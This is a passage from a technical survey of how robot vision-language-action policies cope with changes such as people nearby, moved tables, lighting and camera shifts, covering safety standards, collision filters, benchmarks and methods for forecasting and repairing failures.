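Song and colleagues then changed the person's appearance and the surroundings, without further training. The table shows the results for π0.5.

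| Change | Tasks | Usual success | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing in unfamiliar colours | All six, average | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| People with unfamiliar body shapes | All six, average | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| Nature-scene backdrop | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |
| Nature-scene backdrop | Bread storage | 70% | 65% |
| Two people instead of one | Waste sorting | 65% | 65% |

The drops in success for clothing and body shape are close to what chance could produce with 120 trials per condition. Most of the additional failures were handling errors, and the robot yielded about as often as before. But an unfamiliar body shape made it follow pointing gestures less reliably. With two people present, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions occurred when the two people moved at once, which never happened in the training data.

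These tests cover a narrow range of human behaviour. The recordings come from one workspace and ten operators, and the people in the trials followed a script. A child who grabs at the gripper, or somebody who trips, could move in ways unlike anything in the data. To protect their own staff during recording, Song and colleagues kept an emergency-stop button within reach and gave everyone a safety briefing rather than relying on learned yielding.

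### Hands in simulation

Simulation lets researchers test collisions with hands without risking injury. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed simulated human hands holding objects in the robot's path. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations of this and other safety tasks. Any safety violation ended the episode and counted as a failure.

The strongest model, π0.5, succeeded in 55% of episodes with stationary hands and 59% with moving ones. When the hands took unfamiliar poses and held unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 51% of episodes and collided in 10%. Most of its other failures presumably came from slowness or hesitation, since Cui and colleagues describe models that halted, wavered or ran out of time without hitting anything. A motion planner with privileged information about the scene succeeded in 87% of episodes and never collided.

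With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, π0.5 collided only slightly less often, in 10% of episodes instead of 12.7%. If each rate comes from 150 episodes, as the test design implies, the difference is about four collisions and could easily be chance.

When Cui and colleagues removed the obstacles from a related set of tasks, π0.5 took a direct path to its target, although its training had always included obstacles. It had therefore learned to respond to what was in the way rather than simply memorising detours. But a policy that usually responds correctly can still be unsafe beside a person, where a one-in-ten collision rate would be unacceptable.

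### What safety standards require

Industrial safety standards limit how fast a robot may move near a person or how hard it may hit them, without relying on its controller to make good decisions about people. The main guidance for robots that share space with people is ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It sets out four modes of operation, which *ANNIE* (2025) summarises. In one, the robot works only until a person enters its area. Two others allow the person and the robot to move at the same time.

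In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the person and the robot, and the robot has to keep enough distance to stop before they touch. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved. Let v be the robot's speed towards the person, v_h the person's speed towards the robot, T the system's reaction time, a the robot's braking deceleration, and C an allowance for errors in sensing. If the robot brakes steadily, the required distance is

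S = v_h × (T + v/a) + v × T + v²/(2a) + C

The first term is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. The second and third are the distances the robot travels while the system reacts and while the robot brakes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², the person walks at 1.6 m/s, and C is 10 cm. A sensor system that reacts in 0.1 seconds needs a distance of about 0.8 m. The plain DeepMind policy takes new images only once a second, so a person who steps forward just after one image could go unseen for a full second. If that policy were the only safeguard, the required distance would be about 2.7 m, even if it always recognised people and stopped.

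Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how much energy the robot can transfer to the person. The permitted speed depends on the maximum force for the part of the body at risk, on how stiff that part is, and on the effective masses of the robot and the body part:

v_max = F_max / √(k × m), with 1/m = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness, and m_r and m_h are the two masses. The robot can therefore move faster when the part of the body it might hit is light and soft and has a high force limit. A policy trained only to reproduce movements does not have these limits built in.

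### Why the protection usually sits outside the policy

A separate controller can enforce both rules by checking the distance or speed and overriding the policy's command, however the policy chose it. Engineers can test that controller once and keep it when they retrain the policy. They also don't have to show, from a finite set of trials, that a neural network will respond correctly to every person who might approach. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* notes that collision avoidance learned from demonstrations may not generalise to new arrangements, and describes outer layers that restrict a VLA's speed and range of movement or replace unsafe commands.

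Many recent filters use a control barrier function, a measure h of how far the robot is from an unsafe state. In a simple case, h is the distance between the arm and a stationary hazard. At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

Agarwal sets α to 10 per second, so the arm may approach the hazard at up to 50 cm/s from 5 cm away, but only 10 cm/s from 1 cm away. Commands that already satisfy the condition pass through unchanged.

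In Agarwal's moving-hazard simulations, a filter that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm reduced collisions from 66% to 27% of episodes and raised safe success from 29% to 50%. A real arm touched the hazard in three of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. Their filter raised π0.5's collision-avoidance rate from 23% to 91% on a simulated benchmark, and they also ran it on a real arm while people interfered with the task.

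These filters cannot yet replace certified protection. A mathematical guarantee of safety requires accurate information about the robot and the hazard, and Agarwal's applies only if the hazard is stationary. His system estimates the hazard's shape from camera images and periodically updates the hazard's position. If it can't find a command that satisfies the safety conditions, it carries out the policy's original command instead of stopping the robot.

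Vision-language models are not ready to provide the missing supervision either. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether three of them could judge from video if a robot was safely clear, in contact or about to make contact. The best model scored 56% on a measure that accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms, compared with 74% for an expert human.

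A filter can also interfere with the task. *VLSA* (2025) describes a robot that avoided an obstacle but then failed because the detour had raised its arm higher than it usually was in training. From there, the policy behaved erratically and could not return to its target. The detour caused a distribution shift much like that from a moved table, because it left the arm at an unfamiliar height above its work.

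Teaching policies to yield has a practical benefit even when a separate safety system protects the person. In HABIT's box-packing task, the person and the robot got in each other's way about three times per trial. A robot that relied entirely on its safety system would have to stop or slow down each time, then continue from wherever that left its arm. Demonstrations of retreating and resuming at least give a policy examples of how to continue.

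## Why it is hard to guess which changes will matter

Majumdar and colleagues found that moving a table reduced the policy's performance far more than having a person nearby, which they described as the reverse of what one might expect. Other researchers have measured the effects of many more changes, and their rankings differ often enough that one robot's weak points are a poor predictor of another's.

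### A ranking from one real robot

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to rank factors on real hardware. The team used a one-armed mobile robot with cameras in its head, controlled by RT-1, a policy that takes instructions in words. The policy learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations, and the team tested it on picking up six objects from the top of a cabinet.

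| Change | What the team did | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left the scene as in training | 91.7% |
| Background | Put patterned paper on the wall behind the workspace | 88.9% |
| Lighting | Added bright lamps with coloured filters | 83.3% |
| Distractors | Swapped the other objects for new ones | 80.6% |
| Table texture | Put patterned paper on the cabinet top | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | Turned the robot's head | 45.8% |

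The rates for the changed conditions are consistent with 24 or 36 trials each, which is too few to rank backgrounds, lighting and distractors reliably. The effect of the patterned paper's position is clearer. The same paper lowered the success rate by three percentage points behind the workspace and by 39 on the cabinet top. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than two of every thousand experiments. One likely reason for the gap is that paper on the cabinet surrounds the object, so it changes the part of the image that the policy needs to find the object.

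The training data probably matter too. Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a set of simulated tasks with 11 adjustable factors. In simulation, new backgrounds hurt performance more than new lighting or distractors did, but on the real robot they hurt it least. The team suggests that this is because the real demonstrations included many backgrounds but less variety in lighting and distractors. The simulated robot and its network also differed from the real ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

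In a comparison on the real robot, the team trained the same network on two datasets of equal size, one recorded entirely in the test setting and the other mostly elsewhere, with other tasks such as opening a fridge. The two policies did about equally well under most changes, but with new distractors the policy trained only in the test setting succeeded in 75.0% of trials and the other in 44.4%. A ranking of the factors based on one policy would therefore have misjudged the effect of distractors on the other, even though the robot and the network were the same.

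Factor World also varies the position of the table, which the team found impractical to do on the real robot. New table positions were about as hard as new table textures. The gap between success rates in training and new environments roughly doubled as the team widened the range of positions from 2.5 to 7.5 cm either side of the centre. The last widening, from 5 to 7.5 cm, applied only to horizontal position, so this is weak evidence about height. With 100 training environments instead of five, the gap shrank for every factor, from as much as 40 percentage points to less than 10. A ranking of factors made with little variety in the training data may therefore mostly disappear when the data is more varied.

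### Why studies disagree about lighting

Changes in lighting did little harm on Xie and colleagues' robot. In *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), a simulation benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 kinds of change, they were among the three most harmful changes, along with the number of distractors and the colour of the target object. Coloured light also clearly harmed the DeepMind policies, but the models in *RoboLab* tolerated large changes in lighting.

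Part of the disagreement may come from cameras adjusting their exposure. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four policies to put a green ball in a basket, then tested them in a room with less than a tenth of the usual light. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 trials in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. In dim light, the fixed camera's image was only 3% darker on average and the wrist camera's 19% darker. Both cameras were set to adjust their exposure automatically, which probably compensated for most of the lost light. Simulated lighting changes usually alter the image directly, without this correction.

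The colours in Cowling's images were even less intuitive. Teams often measure a room's brightness before a robot test to make sure that it matches the training conditions, and Cowling did so. But in normal light, the supposedly unchanged condition, the fixed camera's images were 47% more saturated than the training images, while those in dim light matched the training images closely.

This experiment doesn't show that the policies can cope with dark images, because they hardly saw any, and Cowling did not repeat it with the exposure locked. The results also don't rule out a drop of ten percentage points. Automatic correction can remove a slight tint, but if a lamp emits only blue light, no camera setting can recover how the scene would have looked in red. That may be why the DeepMind policies performed worse under coloured light.

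Camera correction is unlikely to explain RoboLab's results, because the test images came from a simulator. The models were trained on DROID, a large collection of real-world robot recordings, so variety in the training data is a more likely explanation.

### The same change in different models

A change can also be harmless to one model but make another fail. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change to the simulated LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for six of the models and the average for all ten. "Start pose" means the arm began with different joint angles, and "layout" means the experimenters added objects or moved the target.

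| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Start pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
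| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average of all ten | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

Image noise barely affected π0-FAST, but only one other condition reduced NORA's performance more. π0 failed almost completely when its arm started in a different pose, though a person might expect a robot with cameras to manage from any starting position.

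The wrist camera accounts for some of these differences. Under changed lighting, OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points with its wrist camera and 27 without it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero. A forecaster who looked only at the fixed camera's view would therefore overestimate the harm from changed lighting.

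The average for a category of changes can hide a more important difference within it. When Fei and colleagues split the layout changes in two, five of the models lost little from added objects, but success dropped sharply when the target moved. Moving the target changes the correct movement, as moving the table did in the DeepMind experiment, while added objects leave it unchanged, as the person nearby did.

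Some apparent robustness comes from ignoring an input that ought to matter. Rewording the instructions did less harm on average than any other change except new backgrounds, but a rewording test alone can't distinguish a model that understands the instruction from one that ignores it. To check, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, and on one group of tasks OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without it. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

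Other policies do depend on how the instruction is worded. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports results for SmolVLA on LIBERO's long tasks under the same seven kinds of change. Rewording the instructions did by far the most damage, cutting success from 79% to 6%, while changing the lighting left it at 60%. The length of the tasks may be part of the reason, since OpenVLA-OFT's success rate also fell most on long tasks when it was given no instruction.

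### Changes that a photograph does not show

*LIBERO-RIG*, the benchmark behind the table-height results, also varies ten other features of the robot's hardware and setup. The table ranks all eleven by the average success rate of eight VLAs when each change was set to the middle of five sizes. With no change, the average was 93.2%.

| Change | Size | Average success | Visible in a still image? |
|---|---|---|---|
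| Fixed camera moved | 20° around the workspace, and 1.2 times nearer or further | 44.8% | Yes |
| Fixed camera turned | 10° | 59.6% | Yes |
| Robot's base moved | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% | Yes |
| Commands executed in a rotated direction | 10° | 75.2% | No |
| Fixed camera's field of view changed | 8° | 77.7% | Yes |
| Control rate changed | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | 78.6% | No |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6% | Yes |
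| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | 84.6% | Only close up |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 1 cm | 89.0% | Yes, in the wrist view |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% | No |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 1 cm and 2° | 93.1% | No |

The ranking of changes depends on the sizes chosen, because 10 degrees of camera rotation and 4 cm of table height have no common scale. At the next size up, the worst change is a drop in the control rate to five commands a second. At the largest size, the worst is executing commands in a direction 25 degrees off, which cuts average success to 28% even though the first camera image is the same as usual.

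Which changes matter most also depends on the model. π0.5 had the highest success rate averaged over all changes and sizes, but it was the most sensitive of the eight models to a moved wrist camera, succeeding in 67% of attempts. NORA has no wrist camera, so this change could not affect it.

X-VLA did far worse than π0.5 when the table moved, but better with rotated commands. It averaged 97% over the five sizes of rotation, perhaps because it uses absolute actions, while π0.5 averaged 75%. A designer who knew only π0.5's results would have guessed X-VLA's weak point wrongly.

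The benchmark's designers also guessed wrong about the control rate. In July 2026 they recorded a prediction that changing it would do little harm. This was right for a small change, from 20 commands a second to 25, but at five a second average success fell to 15%.

The cause was that the arm overshoots when commands arrive more slowly. At the normal rate, it covers only about 17% of each requested displacement before the next command arrives, so the policies have learned to request much larger movements than the arm will make. At five commands a second, the arm has four times as long and covers about 64%. When the designers replayed one sequence of eight commands at this rate, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

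The more obvious explanations, a slower arm and outdated images, were wrong. At the slower rate, the arm could still move at about 94% of its normal speed, and the objects did not move by themselves while the robot acted on old images. Predicting the result would have required knowing how the controller had shaped the demonstrations, and even that would not have been enough for every model. At 100 commands a second, π0.5 still succeeded in 93% of attempts, while Cosmos Policy succeeded in 14%.

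### One tablecloth in two tasks

The same model can also react differently to the same change in different tasks. In *Ego Guidance* (November 2026), the experimenters trained a separate version of π0.5 and of their own model for each task. They then covered a real robot's table with a checkered cloth. They also tried dimming the white light and adding a coloured one that cycled 1.5 times a second. They ran each model ten times in each condition.

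| Task | Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Tablecloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cucumber between plates | π0.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Move a cucumber between plates | The team's model | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Hand over a flower and put it in a vase | π0.5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Hand over a flower and put it in a vase | The team's model | 8 | 2 | 2 |

For π0.5 alone, chance would produce the difference between seven and two successes about seven times in a hundred. But both models show the same pattern. Together they succeeded in 15 of 20 cucumber trials with the cloth and 4 of 20 flower trials, a gap that chance would produce only about once in a thousand experiments.

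The experiment doesn't show why the tasks differ. The cucumber lay on a plate, so the cloth changed the table around it but not the surface beneath it. That would fit Xie and colleagues' results with patterned paper. The flower task also requires more precision, because the robot must pass the flower from one hand to the other in mid-air, then fit it into a vase. A small visual error that would still let the robot grasp a cucumber might make the handover fail.

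Studies can also use the same name for different changes. In the November tests, distractors did more harm than the tablecloth or lighting, averaged over both tasks, but they did only slight harm on Xie and colleagues' robot. The November experimenters put a carrot next to the cucumber and extra flowers next to the flower, and an object that resembles the target poses a harder problem. Xie and colleagues replaced the distractors with different ones, on a robot that had seen cluttered scenes throughout training.

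### Two changes at once

Forecasting gets harder still if changes interact. Let s₀ be the success rate with no change, s_A and s_B the rates with each change alone, and s_AB the rate with both. If each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, then

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s₀

Xie and colleagues found a milder combined effect in Factor World. For 16 of 21 pairs of changes, success with both was within 6% of success with the more harmful one alone. On the real robot, the success rate was 50.0% with new table textures and distractors together, and 52.8% with new textures alone. The formula predicts 46.4% for the combination, but a few dozen trials are too few to distinguish that from 50%.

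Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with OpenVLA-OFT, using 2,000 trials for each change and each pair of changes. They measured the covariance between the two changes among successful trials, which is negative exactly when s_AB falls below the value in the formula. It was consistently negative, so pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects would imply.

The two studies used different models, tasks and sizes of change, any of which could explain why their results differ. Perhaps a policy with two cameras can rely on one when a change spoils the other's view, until a further change spoils both. Whatever the reason, testing factors one at a time may overstate how well a policy will work when several things in a room have changed.

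### How well people actually forecast

Practitioners often warn that people cannot see which changes matter. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating policies, notes that shifts in sunlight, backgrounds or object positions can affect a policy without being obvious to a person. It describes a policy that failed all eight trials, which the team took as a sign that the setup had changed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a change too small to notice can take a policy outside the conditions its training data cover.

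These warnings rest on experience. No published study appears to have asked people to forecast how a set of changes would affect a policy and then checked their forecasts against the results. The recorded prediction in LIBERO-RIG comes closest, but one wrong forecast by one team can't show how often such forecasts fail. Most of the other evidence is researchers saying afterwards that a result surprised them. Xie and colleagues, for example, were surprised that training on randomly cropped images helped with new table textures as well as new camera positions. Researchers have little reason to report the results they expected, so published surprises probably make forecasting look harder than it is.

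To test properly why people guess badly, researchers would ask two groups to rank the changes by expected effect on the policy before any trials. The first group would see only photographs of the changed scenes, while the second would also learn what the training data contained, where the cameras were and what kind of actions the policy produced. If the second group's rankings were much more accurate, the main problem would be missing information rather than poor judgment.

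The forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule, such as "changes in geometry do more harm than changes in appearance". This rule correctly identifies camera position and start pose as the most harmful changes in Fei and colleagues' averages, and in the DeepMind case it would have ranked the table change as more harmful than the person. It would have failed on Xie and colleagues' patterned paper, which changed only the look of the cabinet top but did almost as much harm as turning the camera.

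## Predicting weak points without robot trials and repairing them with data

Researchers can also predict a policy's weak points from its own network. Majumdar and colleagues built a program called RoboART (Robotics Auto Red Teaming) that ranks changes by expected harm and predicts a success rate for each. It needs access to the policy, ordinary camera images from the demonstrations, and the policy's success rate in nominal conditions.

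### From an edited image to a predicted success rate

RoboART starts with the first images from recorded episodes that the team held back from training. For each change, the image generator Imagen 3 edits the overhead and wrist images separately, following a written instruction such as to add a black rubbish bin at the edge of the mat without covering any objects.

The generator doesn't always follow the instruction, so RoboART requests four versions of each edit. A vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares them with the original and either picks the best or rejects all four. The team gave this model a shortened instruction because it rejected many acceptable images when given the full one. They used 100 edited observations for each change.

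The policy's encoders then turn each edited observation o into an embedding φ(o), and RoboART measures how far this lies from the embeddings of training observations. It uses the cosine distance, which is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles:

d(o, o′) = 1 − φ(o)·φ(o′) / (‖φ(o)‖ × ‖φ(o′)‖)

The anomaly score s(o) is the average distance from an observation o to its k nearest training observations, where k is 5 for the hybrid policy and 10 for the plain one.

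To decide which scores are too high, RoboART uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples so that it has a known error rate on new examples of the same kind. Let n be the number of held-out, unedited images and R the nominal success rate. The program sorts the n scores from smallest to largest, and the threshold τ is the score in position (n + 1) × R, rounded up. An edited image that scores above τ counts as an anomaly, and

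predicted success = 1 − (share of edited images with s(o) > τ)

For example, if R is 65% and there are 19 held-out images, the threshold is the 13th smallest score, since (19 + 1) × 0.65 = 13. Suppose that score is 0.10, embeddings have only two numbers, and k is 1. If the nearest training embedding is (4, 3), an edited image with embedding (3, 4) has a distance of 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 and counts as normal. One with embedding (0, 5) has a distance of 1 − 15/25 = 0.40 and counts as an anomaly. If 88 of 100 edited images are anomalies, the predicted success rate is 12%. If 35 are, it is 65%, the same as in nominal conditions.

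Conformal prediction guarantees that a new image from nominal conditions has at most a 35% chance of scoring above the threshold. The guarantee does not cover changed conditions, and the nominal images that score above the threshold are not necessarily the ones where the policy fails. The link between anomalies and failures is a hypothesis, which the team tested against the hardware trials.

### How accurate the forecasts were

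The team measured accuracy with Spearman's rank correlation and mean error. The correlation compares the predicted order of the twelve changes with the real order, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The mean error is the average gap between predicted and measured success rates, so 0.10 means ten percentage points. The team also ran the anomaly detector on real photographs from the start of the hardware trials, to test it separately from the image editing.

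| Images | Policy | Rank correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, 100 per change | Hybrid | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Edited, 100 per change | Plain | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| Real, about 20 per change | Hybrid | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Real, about 20 per change | Plain | 0.8 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted the hybrid policy's broad pattern, from severe harm at a new table height to little or none from a nearby person. But the correlations are imprecise because they are based on only twelve changes. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.4 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.8 in the first row and 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.7 in the second.

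The hybrid policy's mean error of 0.10 is about as low as this experiment could have shown. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured in 20 trials is off by about nine points on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to have an error of nearly 0.09. The plain policy's error is twice that, so noise in the hardware trials cannot account for all of it.

The results also depend on k and on the number of training images used for comparison. Across the settings Majumdar and colleagues tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the plain one. The main results come from settings with correlations near the top of those ranges, and a team without hardware results would not know which settings those were.

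For the hybrid policy, real photographs gave worse forecasts than edited ones, which is odd if the edits merely stand in for photographs. Majumdar and colleagues point out that they had only a fifth as many real images as edited ones. But sampling noise from 20 images and 20 trials would produce a mean error of at most about 0.13, and they found 0.20. Some of the accuracy with edited images may therefore be luck, or the edits may have exaggerated the changes that happened to be harmful.

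For the plain policy, the usual threshold classed most of the real photographs from changed conditions as anomalies. The team loosened it by hand, calculating it for a nominal success rate of 80% instead of 65%. They suggest the threshold was unreliable because the policy's embedding is very large and there were only 70 nominal images. The result of 0.8 therefore includes a correction the method would not have made by itself.

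### What the edited images leave out

Zooming the image imitates a new table height reasonably well for an overhead camera, but the right amount of zoom differs between cameras. If the table rises by 5 cm, it looks about 5% larger from a camera 1 m above it and about 14% larger from a wrist camera 40 cm above it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their edited overhead and wrist images do not show a consistent three-dimensional scene. The lighting edits have a similar fault because they leave the objects' shadows unchanged.

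The same edits also recoloured the mat, which makes the forecast for table height hard to interpret. A blue mat alone had one of the three worst forecasts for the hybrid policy, so the new colour could have caused many of the anomalies attributed to height. Running the detector on images with only the zoom, and again on images with only the new colour, would separate the two effects without any robot trials.

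RoboART cannot predict the effects of changes that no camera shows. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. RoboART would miss the collapse in success caused by the slower control rate in *LIBERO-RIG*, which leaves the first image unchanged. Because RoboART uses only the first image of an episode, it can also miss problems that appear once the arm is near the object.

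### A large distance does not show where the arm goes

A policy can succeed or fail whether or not its embedding changes. The table lists the combinations.

| Embedding | Correct movement | RoboART's forecast | What may actually happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely changes | Same | Success | Success |
| Barely changes | Different | Success | Failure by under-reaction |
| Changes a lot | Same | Failure | Success if later layers ignore the change, or failure by over-reaction |
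| Changes a lot | Different | Failure | Success if the policy adjusts correctly, otherwise failure |

The second row is the most worrying for a moved table. If an encoder discarded all information about height, the embedding would stay the same and RoboART would predict no loss, but the gripper would close at the old height. The last row shows the opposite mistake, where RoboART may predict a loss for a policy that follows the table correctly, because that policy needs an embedding that changes with height.

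The forecast was that the DeepMind policies would perform poorly when the table height changed, so their encoders must have registered the zoom in the edited images, the colour, or both. If they registered the zoom, information about height reached the embedding, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the encoders could not detect height. The policies may still have made the same movement at different heights, as in the earlier linear example with w = 0, where two table heights give different inputs but the same grasp.

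Comparing actions instead of embeddings would address this directly. For coloured light, the edited images are enough, because the correct action is the same as for the unedited image, so any large difference is an over-reaction. For table height, the experimenter also needs to know how far the edit was meant to move the table.

### Simulating the whole attempt

Newer methods generate a video of the entire attempt using a video world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will record after a given movement. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, the world model generates the next images, and this repeats until a person or another model judges whether the attempt succeeded.

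*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* calls RoboART's approach heuristic because RoboART uses only first images. The Veo system also reduces disagreement between cameras by having an image editor change only the overhead view and a video model then generate the other three views to match.

A generated video can show how a policy fails, which a predicted success rate cannot. When told to pick up an unfamiliar brush, the simulated robot reached for a familiar banana. In a simulated safety test with the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", its gripper touched a person's hand, and a real robot did the same in a test with props.

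The Veo forecasts for different kinds of change had a linear correlation of 0.86 with real success rates. If that figure is based on only the four kinds of change, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven. The team also reports a ranking error of 0.06, a measure that weights ordering mistakes by the difference in real success rates. With four conditions, swapping one pair whose real rates differ by 12 percentage points would give that value.

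Papers on other world models report closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) pairs a fast world model with a vision-language model that scores the robot's progress. *ProWorld* (2026) also generates the proprioceptive readings that many policies need. *WorldLine* (2026) tests whether the video generated from a recorded sequence of actions ends in the right outcome.

| Method | What it predicted | Reported accuracy |
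|---|---|---|
| RoboART | Effects of 12 changes on each of two policies | Rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 |
| Veo simulator | Effects of four kinds of change on one policy | Linear correlation of 0.86 |
| Jeon and Ye | Performance across tasks and environments | Linear correlation of 0.989, rank correlation of 0.970 |
| *ProWorld* | Success of three policies on four tasks | Linear correlation of 0.95, rank correlation of 0.94 |
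| *WorldLine* | Success or failure of individual attempts | 74% correct |

These figures do not rank the methods, because telling a good policy from a poor one can be much easier than telling which of two changes will hurt the same policy more. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement depends on the policies tested, and that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations.

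Predicted success rates can also correlate highly with real ones and still be far off. Suppose a simulator correctly judges 74% of successful attempts and 74% of failed ones. A policy with a true success rate of 65% would then appear to succeed in 57% of attempts, and one with a true rate of 10% in 31%. Over many attempts, the simulator would rank the two policies correctly but overstate the weaker one's success rate threefold. The Veo forecasts, by contrast, underestimated the real success rates. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), likewise considers such forecasts useful for ranking policies even when the absolute rates do not match.

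For a moved table, the most important errors would be those that overestimate a policy's success. *ProWorld* describes generated videos in which a missed grasp turns into a successful lift. A policy that closed its gripper above a lowered can would pass a test based on such videos. *WorldGym* (2025) found that its world model overestimated the value of actions unlike those in its training data and underestimated the value of familiar ones.

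### Searching for failures automatically

RoboART and the Veo system test changes that somebody has thought of, but the search for harmful changes can also be automated. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), for example, makes small changes to an object's shape until a policy fails to handle it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, use a method called Q-DEG to search a physics simulator for scenes in which a VLA fails. Q-DEG adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and light, and the colours of the background and reflections. It measures failure by having the VLA attempt the task four times in each scene. It then favours scenes that cause more failures or, to keep them varied, have embeddings unlike those of earlier scenes.

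Q-DEG also trains the VLA on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes, mixed with some of the original data. The table shows percentage success rates before and after this training, on ordinary tasks and on difficult scenes excluded from the training data.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4 to 95.6 | 38.0 to 81.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 to 93.8 | 47.2 to 69.1 |
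| π0-FAST | 96.8 to 89.6 | 54.8 to 56.1 |

The training lowered π0-FAST's score by seven points on ordinary tasks and raised it by about one point on the difficult scenes. The other two models gained far more than they lost.

This kind of repair works only if the policy sometimes succeeds. With a 10% success rate, four attempts include at least one success only about a third of the time. If a policy never succeeds at a new table height, the method has nothing to copy, and Q-DEG has no setting for table height in any case. Such a policy needs demonstrations from a person or a planner, unless another fix works, such as removing the proprioceptive state.

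### Retraining on the predicted weak points

Majumdar and colleagues used their motion planner to collect demonstrations under the three changes predicted to hurt the hybrid policy most: blue light, a blue background and a different table height. They spent about an hour on each and collected about 100 demonstrations. They then continued training on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new, which gave each new demonstration roughly two and a half times the weight of an old one.

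Success rose twofold to sevenfold in those three conditions. Under red and green light and on red and green backgrounds, it rose twofold to fivefold without any new data from those conditions. Success also improved in nominal conditions.

Multiples can make gains from a low starting point look larger than they are. If success at the new table height started at 10%, doubling it would give only 20%. In 20 trials, that is a rise from 2 successes to 4, which could easily be chance. A sevenfold rise would give 70%, about the original nominal rate.

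The experiment shows that the policy could improve, but not how much the forecasts contributed. Measuring their contribution would require a comparison policy trained on another 300 demonstrations from nominal conditions, or on 300 spread evenly over all twelve changes. The policy also improved in nominal conditions, which suggests that part of the gain came from more data or longer training.

It also leaves open whether the policy learned to follow the table, because the team reports no test at a third height. If the mat at the new height had a different colour, the policy could have learned to link that colour to a different grasp, as in the example of the blue and pink cloths. The new demonstrations on a blue mat at the original height would break that link only if the mat at the new height was also blue.

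### Which combinations to record

A robot in use may face a new table height and a new object or surface at the same time, and it is rarely practical to demonstrate every combination. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, tested whether a policy can combine changes it has seen only separately. Their robot put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors with four values each: fork type, fork position, container type, table height and table texture.

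Covering every combination would take 1,024 setups. The team started from one standard setup and changed a single factor at a time, which took 16 setups with ten demonstrations each. For comparison, they recorded 160 demonstrations of the standard setup alone. They trained policies on each set together with BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot recordings, and another policy on the varied set without it.

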